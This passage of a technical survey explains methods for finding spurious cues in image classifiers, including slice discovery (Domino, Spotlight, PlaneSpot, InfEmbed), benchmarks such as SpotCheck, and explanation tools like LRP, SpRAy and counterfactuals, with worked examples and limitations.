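Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which the frequencies of labels and predictions differ most. A slice in which 95% of the labels but only 10% of the predictions are "cow" ranks high. A slice with equal numbers of cows called camels and camels called cows would rank last, because its label and prediction frequencies would match. To discourage such mixtures, Domino starts the fitting from slices that each contain mostly one combination of label and prediction.

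The third step captions each slice, using only phrases from a list of thousands, such as "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. Domino embeds the phrases with CLIP, averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then chooses the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For the cows on sand, subtracting the average cow embedding should remove most of what is typical of cows and leave something close to "sand" or "beach".

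### Spotlight, PlaneSpot and influence embeddings

Domino divides all the data into slices, whereas the method that d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Spotlight* searches for one bad region at a time. It uses the classifier's own embeddings. An example with embedding $x_i$ and loss $\ell_i$ gets a weight that falls from 1 at the region's centre $\mu$ to 0 at its edge, and the method moves and resizes the region to solve

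$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad k_i = \max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\right), \qquad \sum_i k_i \ge S .$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the region could shrink to the single example with the highest loss. The researchers set $S$ to 2% of the data for image datasets and 5% for others. To find further regions, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

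For a network that classified faces by gender, successive spotlights highlighted profile views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces. On Amazon reviews, the first spotlight highlighted reviews in Spanish, which a model trained only on English consistently classified as negative.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which relies on clustering being easier in fewer dimensions. For the images of one class, PlaneSpot projects the classifier's embeddings onto a plane, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, and fits a mixture model to the three coordinates. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 8, so it ranks above a cluster of five misclassified images, which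 scores 5.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test examples by the training examples that drive their errors. They use influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if someone removed a training example $z'$ and retrained the model:

$$I(z',z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

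where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to them. Two errors have the same cause, in this sense, if each training example has a similar influence on both. Comparing these influences directly would take one number per training example. The method, InfEmbed, instead gives each example a short list of numbers, usually 100, chosen so that the dot product of two lists approximates the influence of one example on the other. It then applies k-means to the lists.

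A simplified case shows which examples end up together. If only the network's last layer counts and $H$ is ignored, the similarity of two examples is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\; x^{\top}x',$$

where $x$ is the embedding, $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A cow that the model calls a camel with 90% confidence has $y-p = (0.9, -0.9)$. The first factor is 1.62 for two such cows, 0.018 for one of them and a cow correctly classified with 99% confidence, and −1.62 for one of them and a camel called a cow with 90% confidence. The formula therefore separates different kinds of error without a $\gamma$ to set.

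InfEmbed can also list a slice's "opponents", the training examples that most increase the model's loss on that slice. Wang and colleagues tested this on X-rays used to estimate bone age. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one age group and left the test images unchanged. The worst slice was then mostly test images from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the added signal. Because every training image in the group had the signal, we can't tell from this figure alone whether the effect came from the signal or the age group. But training images normally help a model classify other images from their own group, so finding them among the opponents is a strong hint that something is wrong with them.

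### Precision@10

To compare methods, researchers need cases in which they already know the faulty slices. The usual score, Precision@10, takes the ten images that a method places most confidently in a returned slice and calculates the share that belongs to a known slice. Each known slice is matched with the returned slice that gives it the highest share, and the score is the average over the known slices. Suppose a method returns three slices of the cow and camel photographs:

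| Returned slice | Cows on sand in top ten | Camels on grass in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

Slice A best matches cows on sand, with a precision of 0.8, and slice B best matches camels on grass, with 0.6, so the average Precision@10 is 0.7.

The score ignores the rest of each slice and does not penalize useless slices such as C. Someone who doesn't know the cue would have to examine all three without knowing which to trust. Returning more slices also makes a chance match more likely. If 5% of the images belong to a known slice and a method returns 20 random groups, there is an over 80% chance that at least one group will have two or more of those images in its top ten.

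Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 trained models with known slices. The errors in each slice came from a rare subgroup, wrong labels or a spurious correlation. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For 41% of the spurious-correlation slices in ordinary photographs, Domino's first caption, chosen from thousands of phrases, was the slice's name or a synonym.

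However, Domino's grouping step was less useful on the correlation slices. For these slices in ordinary photographs, a simple baseline that sorts images by their true and predicted labels had a higher Precision@10. The cow example shows how this can happen. The background-only model mistakes exactly the ten cows on sand for camels, so listing the errors by class already gives a perfect slice. When a cue is this strong, a person may not need a clustering algorithm to collect the errors, but still has to work out what they have in common.

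CLIP embeddings beat the classifier's own by nearly 0.15 on ordinary photographs overall, but by much less on correlation slices, presumably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, InfEmbed, which derives its embeddings from the classifier, outscored Domino on correlation slices by 0.55 to 0.45 for ordinary photographs, 0.62 to 0.60 for medical images and 0.65 to 0.55 for brain recordings.

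### SpotCheck: planting known blind spots

A real model may have faults that nobody has recorded, so a slice that matches no known fault could still reveal a real one. Plumb and colleagues removed this uncertainty with SpotCheck, a set of artificial images of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in colour, size and texture. The network's task is to detect whether an image contains a square. To plant a blind spot, such as images with a striped square and orange text, they mislabelled every matching training image. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

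Plumb and colleagues also used a stricter test than Precision@10. Under this test, a method discovers a blind spot if some of its groups together cover at least 80% of the blind spot and at least 80% of the images in each of those groups belong to it. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no blind spot. The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

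| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the blind spots in real photographs. Wang and colleagues later ran part of SpotCheck and reported a discovery rate of 91% and a false discovery rate of 15% for InfEmbed, compared with 85% and 7% for PlaneSpot.

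SpotCheck also tested what makes blind spots harder to find. Every method found a smaller share of them when a model had two or three instead of one, often because the method merged several into one group. Blind spots that required more features to describe were harder to find for every method except Spotlight. All the methods struggled when a blind spot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own embeddings, were less sensitive to the type of feature than Domino.

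Settings mattered too. Two minimum sizes for Spotlight gave nearly the same average result but differed on which blind spots they found.

These findings apply only indirectly to spurious cues. SpotCheck creates blind spots by training the network on wrong labels, so the network learns the wrong answers for them. A network that relies on a spurious cue instead fails because the cue suggests the wrong label. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots created with wrong labels differ from those that arise naturally.

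### Masking what the model ignores

CLIP embeds the whole image, including parts that had no effect on the classifier. If some of the misclassified cows stand behind fences, Domino may group them by fence even though the sand caused the errors. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) uses an attribution map to prevent this. Grad-CAM, a common way of making such maps, scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction. ViG-Bias removes the regions that score below a threshold and gives CLIP only the rest. Ideally, this removes the fence and keeps the sand, a cue that influenced the prediction but is irrelevant to the task.

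Masking raised Domino's Precision@10 from 0.90 to 0.92 on Waterbirds and from 0.87 to 0.90 on CelebA. The gains were larger for FACTS on NICO++, a collection in which the researchers linked categories such as birds and plants to contexts such as grass and water. When the link held for 90% of the images, masking raised FACTS's score from 0.61 to 0.67 but left Domino's at 0.24 on this harder problem.

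ViG-Bias works only when the cue occupies a particular region. Marani and colleagues note that it will miss cues spread over the whole image, such as a difference in brightness between two scanners. It also depends on an accurate attribution map, because if the map doesn't highlight the cue, the method will remove the cue before clustering.

### Slices from concepts and written hypotheses

Domino's captions come from CLIP, so they don't show how the classifier reached its decision. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) address this in *CB-SLICE* by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named properties, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the label from those properties alone. CB-SLICE finds the properties that most affect the label predictions on misclassified images, then clusters those images by the model's predictions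 for these properties. It describes each cluster by the properties that most determine which images belong to it.

The researchers compared CB-SLICE with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and HiBug2, which tags images with attributes and searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. The Precision@10 scores below are for concept bottleneck models that learned the properties first and the labels second.

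| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CelebA (predicting gender) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE scored highest on three datasets and about the same as GEORGE on MetaShift. Part of its advantage may come from clustering only the misclassified images, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. But the model also had a list of properties that already included the cue. The Waterbirds list contained the backgrounds, and the researchers added "red" to the digits list after colouring 90% of the images with two ones. The results are therefore good evidence that CB-SLICE can pick the cue out of a list, but not that it can find a cue missing from the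 list.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends slice discovery to object detection, where a model has to locate each object, and segmentation, where it has to outline each one. A single photograph can contain dozens of objects, so GH-ESD examines errors object by object. It also generates descriptions before searching for slices. A language model generates descriptions of possible failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", some from general knowledge and others from captions of the data. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each description fits each object on a scale from 0 to 1.

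GH-ESD keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the objects scoring above 0.5, fits straight lines to small stretches of the sorted list, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2, meaning that the error rate rises by more than two percentage points for every 0.1 added to the score. This guards against groups that have many errors only because the second model misjudged which objects fit the description.

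To test the method, Zhang and colleagues had experts define 21 detection slices and 21 segmentation slices from the errors of real models. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73 on detection, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, and 0.805 on segmentation, where the researchers tested no other method. It also left people much less to read, returning 102 detection slices compared with HiBug2's 3,666. Of these, 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched a known one, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

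Most of this success came from failures that a language model could predict without seeing the data. Descriptions based on general knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those drawn from the data alone scored 0.21. Many of the failures were also ordinary visual difficulties, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck. GH-ESD scored zero on only one segmentation slice, surfboards on land, which the segmentation model missed because it relied on surrounding water. Spurious correlations produce this kind of failure, though one slice out of 21 is weak evidence.

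### Limits of working from errors

Besides spurious cues, wrong labels and inherently difficult examples can cause high error rates. Among the Amazon reviews that d'Eon and colleagues examined, those with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint that a CD was "a waste of money" with a rating of at least four stars. Spotlight avoided most of these because they were scattered across the embedding space, but labelling errors can also be systematic. InfEmbed found a slice of 139 news articles on which the model's accuracy was 3%. Nearly all were labelled "science and technology" and the model classified them as "business", but many were about technology companies and the labels may have been wrong. Spotlight's group of young children probably reflects the difficulty of judging a small child's gender from a photograph, which would remain even if all spurious cues were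 removed.

The error rate within a slice can also mislead. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the other 10%, and a person would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. Checking the description on newly collected images would reveal the mistake. A user study of Domino and PlaneSpot has examined whether people arrive at correct descriptions in the first place.

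A cue is hard to find if the embedding doesn't represent it. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the text used to train the embedding mentions features that might be correlated with the label. This is reasonable for beaches in photo captions, but a radiologist has little reason to mention the metal token at the edge of an X-ray. The classifier's own embedding is more likely to represent the cue, since a model cannot use a cue without representing it somewhere. However, the cue may have a small effect on that embedding compared with other features.

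The most serious problem arises when the cue also holds in the held-out data. On a random fifth of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, a model that uses only the background would make about four errors, too few to show a clear pattern, and it would make none if the correlation were perfect. Wang and colleagues list this as a major limitation of their method, and it applies to every method that starts from errors.

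This problem tends not to show up in benchmarks, because they contain more cue-conflicting images. Eyuboglu and colleagues used correlations between 0.2 and 0.8. If the label and cue each occur in half the images, then 10% to 40% of the images are cue-conflicting, compared with 2% in the cow example. The evenly split validation set of Waterbirds also produces many errors, and Zhang and colleagues list a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues instead drew their validation images from the training set, where only 5% are cue-conflicting, and Domino scored 0.53 on an ordinary network. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap, but the second set-up is closer to what someone who doesn't know the cue would face. That person could test the model on images from another source, as Zech and colleagues did with the Indiana X-rays, but would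 need luck to choose a source where the cue no longer matches the label.

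## Inspecting explanations of predictions, one by one and in clusters

Unlike a list of errors, an explanation can be useful even when the prediction is correct. For example, it can reveal that a model labeled a photograph of a cow "cow" because of the grass. An explanation could therefore expose a cue that matches the label in every available image.

Explanations can also distinguish models that reach the same answers for different reasons, while accuracy cannot. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher-vector classifier on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of objects. A Fisher-vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small patches across an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The scores below are average precisions, which are high when a model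 ranks images containing the object above those without it.

| Class | Fisher-vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The older model, a Fisher-vector classifier, scored about as well as the network on horses, but attribution maps suggested that the two relied on different parts of the image. The network's maps highlighted the horse, while the older model's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. For boats, the older model responded mostly to the water below the boat, so it would probably do badly on boats stored on land. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and the scores revealed neither problem.

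### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output score among the pixels of the input. It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and connects to neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = w_{ij}x_i$ and its relevance is

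$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to 1, so total relevance is conserved from layer to layer. The pixel relevances therefore add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

As a small example, suppose a network has two inputs, one for the background and one for the animal, and two hidden neurons. For one photograph, the contributions are:

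| | To neuron A | To neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| From the background | 4 | 2 |
| From the animal | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

Neuron A has an outgoing weight of 1 and adds 5 to the score for "cow". Neuron B has an outgoing weight of 0.5 and adds 2, so the score is 7. Going backwards, A receives a relevance of 5 and B a relevance of 2. The background gets four fifths of A's relevance and half of B's, or 4 + 1 = 5. The animal gets the rest, 1 + 1 = 2. The total is still 7, and most of it comes from the background.

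The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron, the total is 0.1, and a neuron with a relevance of 1 would pass 50 to one input and −49 to the other. A common remedy is to add a constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the total. With $\epsilon = 1$, the inputs get about 4.545 and −4.455, but these add up to only 0.09 instead of 1, so relevance is no longer conserved. Bach and colleagues accepted this because $\epsilon = 100$ gave them the best maps for the Fisher-vector classifier.

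They tested the maps by replacing regions of the image with random content, one after another, starting with the most relevant, and recording how fast the score fell. The score should fall quickly if the map is good, and it fell faster with the LRP maps than with a random order. This check is useful because a map can look sensible to a person without reflecting what the model used.

Bach and colleagues also calculated a single ratio for each map by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. A ratio of 3 would mean that, on average, pixels outside the box counted three times as much as those inside. The Fisher-vector classifier had particularly high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, whose surroundings are usually water and sky. The ratio can point to suspicious classes before anyone looks at individual maps, but it requires bounding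 boxes and cannot reveal a cue inside them.

### The tag on the horse pictures

The horse example has become the standard illustration of this approach. In a single map, almost all of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance fell on the bottom left corner, and Bach and colleagues noticed the tag there only on careful inspection. The average map for the class was also concentrated in that corner. When they removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher-vector classifier's map changed completely, while the neural network's hardly changed.

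Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) returned to the same case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The tag, which named the source of the picture, appeared on about a fifth of the horse images. Pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Since only the tag had changed, this shows directly that the classifier relied on it. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was reading the faces of the people asking them. Many researchers now call a model that relies on a spurious cue a "Clever Hans" predictor.

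The discovery needed some luck, or at least a common cue. When a fifth of the images have a tag, someone who looks at ten random maps has an 89% chance of seeing at least one with the tag. If only 1% of the images had the tag, the chance would be about 10%, and the viewer would need to look at 299 maps to raise it to 95%. Those 299 maps would cover only one class, and the viewer would still have to recognise a single odd map as important.

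### SpRAy: sorting the maps into strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can look at a few examples from each group. The method assumes that a model's maps look alike when it makes decisions in the same way.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps. Shrinking saves time and makes comparisons between maps less sensitive to detail. Two maps that highlight the same tag a few pixels apart may hardly overlap at full size but look almost identical on a coarse grid.

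The next step is to build a graph in which each map is a point, connected to the maps most similar to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a version in which the strength of the connection between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

or zero if neither is among the other's nearest neighbours. The setting $\sigma$ determines how quickly the strength falls with distance. If $S$ is the table of all these strengths and $D$ holds the total strength of each map's connections on its diagonal, then the graph's normalised Laplacian is

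$$L = I - D^{-1}S .$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues show how the graph divides into loosely connected parts. Suppose there are only four maps of cow photographs, where maps 1 and 2 highlight the grass and maps 3 and 4 highlight the cow. The connection strength is 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. If we ignore each map's similarity to itself, every map's connections add up to 1, so $L = I - S$, and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9.

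The number of small eigenvalues before the first large gap, here two, is an estimate of the number of clusters. If the two pairs had no connection to each other, the second eigenvalue would be 0. The first eigenvector gives every map the same value, so it doesn't separate them. The second, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates the grass maps from the animal maps.

With real data, SpRAy represents each map by its values in the first few eigenvectors and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on these values. It also plots the maps in two dimensions with a method such as t-SNE, which places similar items close together. A person then looks at the images and maps in each cluster and decides what they share.

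For the class "horse", SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher-vector classifier. One group of maps highlighted a horse and its rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format pictures. SpRAy found this known cue without being given it as a target.

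Clustering also revealed a cue that manual inspection had missed. In a neural network trained on the same classes, a cluster of aeroplane maps highlighted the edges of the image. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, as the network required. Aeroplane pictures tend to have plain blue sky at the edges, so their padding looked distinctive, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

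This is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse result, because nobody had suspected the padding. It also qualifies the earlier comparison, in which Bach and colleagues listed aeroplanes among the classes for which their neural network used the surroundings least, and concluded that such networks base their decisions on the object itself. The two studies may not have used identical networks, but the padding shows that a model with generally sensible maps can still rely on a spurious cue for some images in a class.

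### ImageNet and deeper layers

A person could plausibly look through the clusters for all 20 classes of Pascal VOC, but the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) scaled SpRAy up to ImageNet by ranking the classes, so that a person can begin with those most likely to contain a separate strategy. They also analysed the face images in Adience and the skin images in ISIC 2019.

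The ranking uses a score for how cleanly a straight boundary can separate a class's clusters. It builds on Fisher's discriminant, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. For two clusters along a single line, with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the discriminant is

$$\frac{(m_1-m_2)^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}.$$

If both standard deviations are 1, a class whose cluster centres are 10 apart scores 50 and a class whose centres are 2 apart scores 2, so a person would look at the first class before the second. A high score means only that the model treats some images of the class very differently from others, which could be because of a watermark or because the class includes both close-ups and distant views. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that, with SpRAy in general, people still have to decide whether an outlying cluster reflects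 a valid strategy or a spurious one.

Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance from layers inside the network. A layer has many channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern across the image, and LRP assigns relevance to each channel at each position. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions gives one number per channel. These totals can help group horse pictures that have the tag in different places. Pixel maps of a tag in the bottom left and a tag in the top right don't overlap, but if the same channels respond to both, the totals will be nearly the same and the pictures can fall into one cluster. However, a list of channel totals is harder for a person to interpret than a heatmap.

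Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, publicly released one program to compute attribution maps, another to cluster them and a third to browse the results. Their sample analysis runs k-means with many different numbers of clusters. The third program shows the images, their maps, the clusters and a two-dimensional plot together, so a viewer can select a group of points and see what its images have in common.

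### Explanations for models without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data whose image representations are used for many later tasks. A cue in those representations can affect all of those tasks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cues with BiLRP, which extends LRP to pairs of images. BiLRP divides the similarity of two images in the model's embedding space among pairs of features, one from each image. The result shows which features make the model represent the two images similarly.

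They tried this on PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, with 2,597 older chest X-rays from the NIH and 535 images from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub. A classifier built on its embeddings detected COVID-19 with an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub images without COVID-19. A possible reason, according to BiLRP, is that much of the similarity between pairs of images with COVID-19 came from text-like annotations that appeared in both.

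Comparing the two sources had also exposed the problem, but it required knowing each image's source. BiLRP needed neither that information nor a disease label, so researchers can run the check before building a classifier, although someone has to choose which pairs of images to examine.

Kauffmann and colleagues found similar behaviour in general-purpose models. CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. Adding a logo to every image in a test on types of truck lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the truck itself. But in pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish. The fault depended on both how each model was trained and the pictures.

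### Changing the image until the answer changes

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the edge of an X-ray, the prediction may depend on the edge's brightness, its width or something printed there. A counterfactual example is more specific because it is a copy of the image changed just enough to flip the prediction, which a person can compare with the original.

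The smallest change that flips a prediction tends to affect the features the model relies on most. Suppose a model computes a score of $4b + a$, where $b$ measures how grassy the background is and $a$ how cow-like the animal is, and answers "cow" if the score is positive. A photograph with $b = a = 1$ scores 5. The nearest point with a score of zero is $b \approx -0.18$ and $a \approx 0.71$, so the background changes by 1.18 and the animal by only 0.29. In the altered picture, most of the grass would be gone and the cow would look much the same.

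With real images, the smallest change in pixel values that flips the classifier's answer is often faint noise that means nothing to a person. Most methods therefore use an image generator to keep the altered picture realistic. The *Reproducibility study* uses the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which makes repeated small changes using a diffusion model. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. The explorer follows a smoothed copy of the classifier to avoid getting stuck on meaningless changes. It also tries to alter one feature at a time, then blocks that direction so that the next counterfactual has to change something else.

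This last step matters when the cue is unknown, because the first counterfactual may change a feature that is relevant to the task. In one of the study's datasets, the task was to detect smiling, and the researchers had added a watermark that was usually more opaque on smiling faces. One counterfactual turned a neutral mouth into a smile, while another revealed the shortcut by making the watermark more opaque without changing the mouth. A person or another model can also label such images and add them to the training data to correct the model's reliance on the shortcut.

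According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, DeGrave and colleagues used both heatmaps and counterfactuals on models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Radiologists judged whether the features highlighted in the heatmaps were relevant. The suspicious ones included arrows, image borders, annotations found in only one dataset, and markers for the left or right side of the body. The researchers then generated versions of the X-rays with a different COVID-19 status. Both relevant and spurious features changed in these versions, so a radiologist still had to tell them apart.

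### Edited X-rays in 2025 and 2026

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled way to edit chest X-rays. Its program, also called RoentMod, adds a condition to a real X-ray from a written description while trying to leave the rest of the image unchanged. The researchers took X-rays with no reported abnormality and made six versions of each, adding a different condition every time: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema), fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They ran four publicly available models on the original and edited images and recorded how the predictions changed for the conditions they had not added.

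In all four models, adding one condition changed the predictions for the others. For example, adding edema changed the prediction for hernia, and adding a lung mass raised the predictions of a model called Ark+ for every condition. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat signs of one illness as evidence of others, and so give generally sicker patients higher scores for every condition.

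Part of the effect may come from the editing. Two radiologists who read 800 edited images found an enlarged heart in 92% of those with added edema and in 35% to 50% of those with other added conditions, so a model that raised its estimate of an enlarged heart may have been right. The change for hernia is harder to explain this way, because the radiologists rarely saw unrequested conditions that were medically unrelated to the requested ones. The four models also reacted to different degrees, with Ark+ affected least, which suggests that editing alone doesn't explain the results. But Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for a radiologist to see. They also showed the radiologists no real images for comparison, so their finding that 93% of the edited images looked realistic may be an overestimate.

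RoentMod mainly tests suspected cues, because a person has to name each condition. It still searches more widely than a test of one suspicion, because six conditions produce 30 pairs of an added condition and a different predicted one, and nobody has to suspect a particular pair in advance. It would miss a cue that is not among the named conditions, such as the metal token in the pneumonia study.

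Other recent work also has difficulty separating the model's behaviour from the editor's. *PRISM* (2025) used a text-guided generator to remove medical devices from chest X-rays and found that a classifier still detected the devices. *PRISM* attributes this to the correlation between devices and fluid around the lungs in the training data. That is plausible, but the classifier might also have detected traces that the generator left behind.

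*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that a generated counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, or side effects of the search. The paper's method constructs the changes from explanations of the classifier instead of using a separate generator. This removes one source of doubt, but there is then no generator to keep the altered images realistic.

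### Moving along one dimension of a generator

Another way to discover a cue is to ask how the images themselves vary. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the list. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a common variant, the β-VAE, which training adjusts to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

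The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z\mid x)$ is from a fixed simple distribution $p(z)$. A larger $\beta$ gives this second term more weight, which tends to make each number in the list represent a separate feature.

To find out what one number represents, a person can vary it, hold the others fixed and watch the decoded image change, which is called a latent traversal. In the cow example, one traversal might gradually turn grass into sand while the animal stays the same. If cows and camels also have very different values of that number, the background is a candidate cue. Müller and colleagues used traversals on chest X-rays and found that the position of the chest in the image was a possible cue. A traversal can show this better than a heatmap, which has no natural way to show that the whole chest is too high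 or too far to the left.

The autoencoder learns from the images, not the classifier, so a traversal reveals a correlation in the data but does not show that the model relies on it. *Shortcut Invariance* bases its repair on correlation alone. While training a classifier, it adds noise to the numbers that correlate with the label, to make the classifier insensitive to them. But relevant features also correlate with the label, so correlation alone does not justify suppressing a feature.

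*Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) brings the classifier into the search. It connects an image generator $G$ to the classifier and calculates how much the score for the true class, $C_i(G(s))$, changes with each of the generator's internal numbers $s_j$:

$$\frac{\partial\, C_i(G(s))}{\partial s_j}.$$

Averaging this over many images ranks the numbers by how much they can lower the correct score, so a person needs to examine traversals only for the top few. The ranking can miss a cue if the generator has no separate number for it or did not learn to draw it, which is a particular risk for small or rare details.

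### Where these procedures go wrong

A heatmap can mislead when the cue is part of the object or occupies the same place. In an extreme case from Geirhos and colleagues, a network identified stars and moons by their position. A heatmap would presumably highlight the star itself, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had recognised its shape. Colour causes the same difficulty, as do facial features when gender is the cue. A counterfactual, such as moving the star without changing its shape, could be more informative in these cases.

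When a cue fills the whole image, a heatmap has no specific region to highlight. Kauffmann and colleagues found such a cue in a simple model that detects faulty products by scoring how far an item's pixels differ from those of flawless examples. The model's heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but they also assigned some relevance to scattered parts of the background for no visible reason.

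The researchers explained this by translating the image into frequencies and back before it entered the model. The translation leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to coarse and fine patterns as well as to places. Much of the unexplained relevance belonged to very fine patterns. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which smooths out such patterns, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Some cues may therefore show up clearly only in a different kind of map, which someone has to think of making.

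SpRAy adds further choices, of which the *Reproducibility study* found the layer to be the most important. In artificial images where the cue was a bright or dark background, relevance from a middle layer separated the two backgrounds clearly, while relevance from near the end of the network split the larger group into fragments. For more complex images, the last layers usually worked best. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports a related pattern: noise spread over a whole image emerges in earlier layers, and a small coloured square in later ones. The right layer therefore depends on the cue, which the person doesn't know.

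Clusters can also reflect where the evidence is rather than what it is. In a mild example, SpRAy split the tagged horse pictures into two groups, counting one cue in two positions as two strategies. Conversely, if a model uses an object's colour in some images and its shape in others, the pixel maps may look the same and end up in one cluster. Using channels instead of pixels should reduce both errors if different channels respond to the different features.

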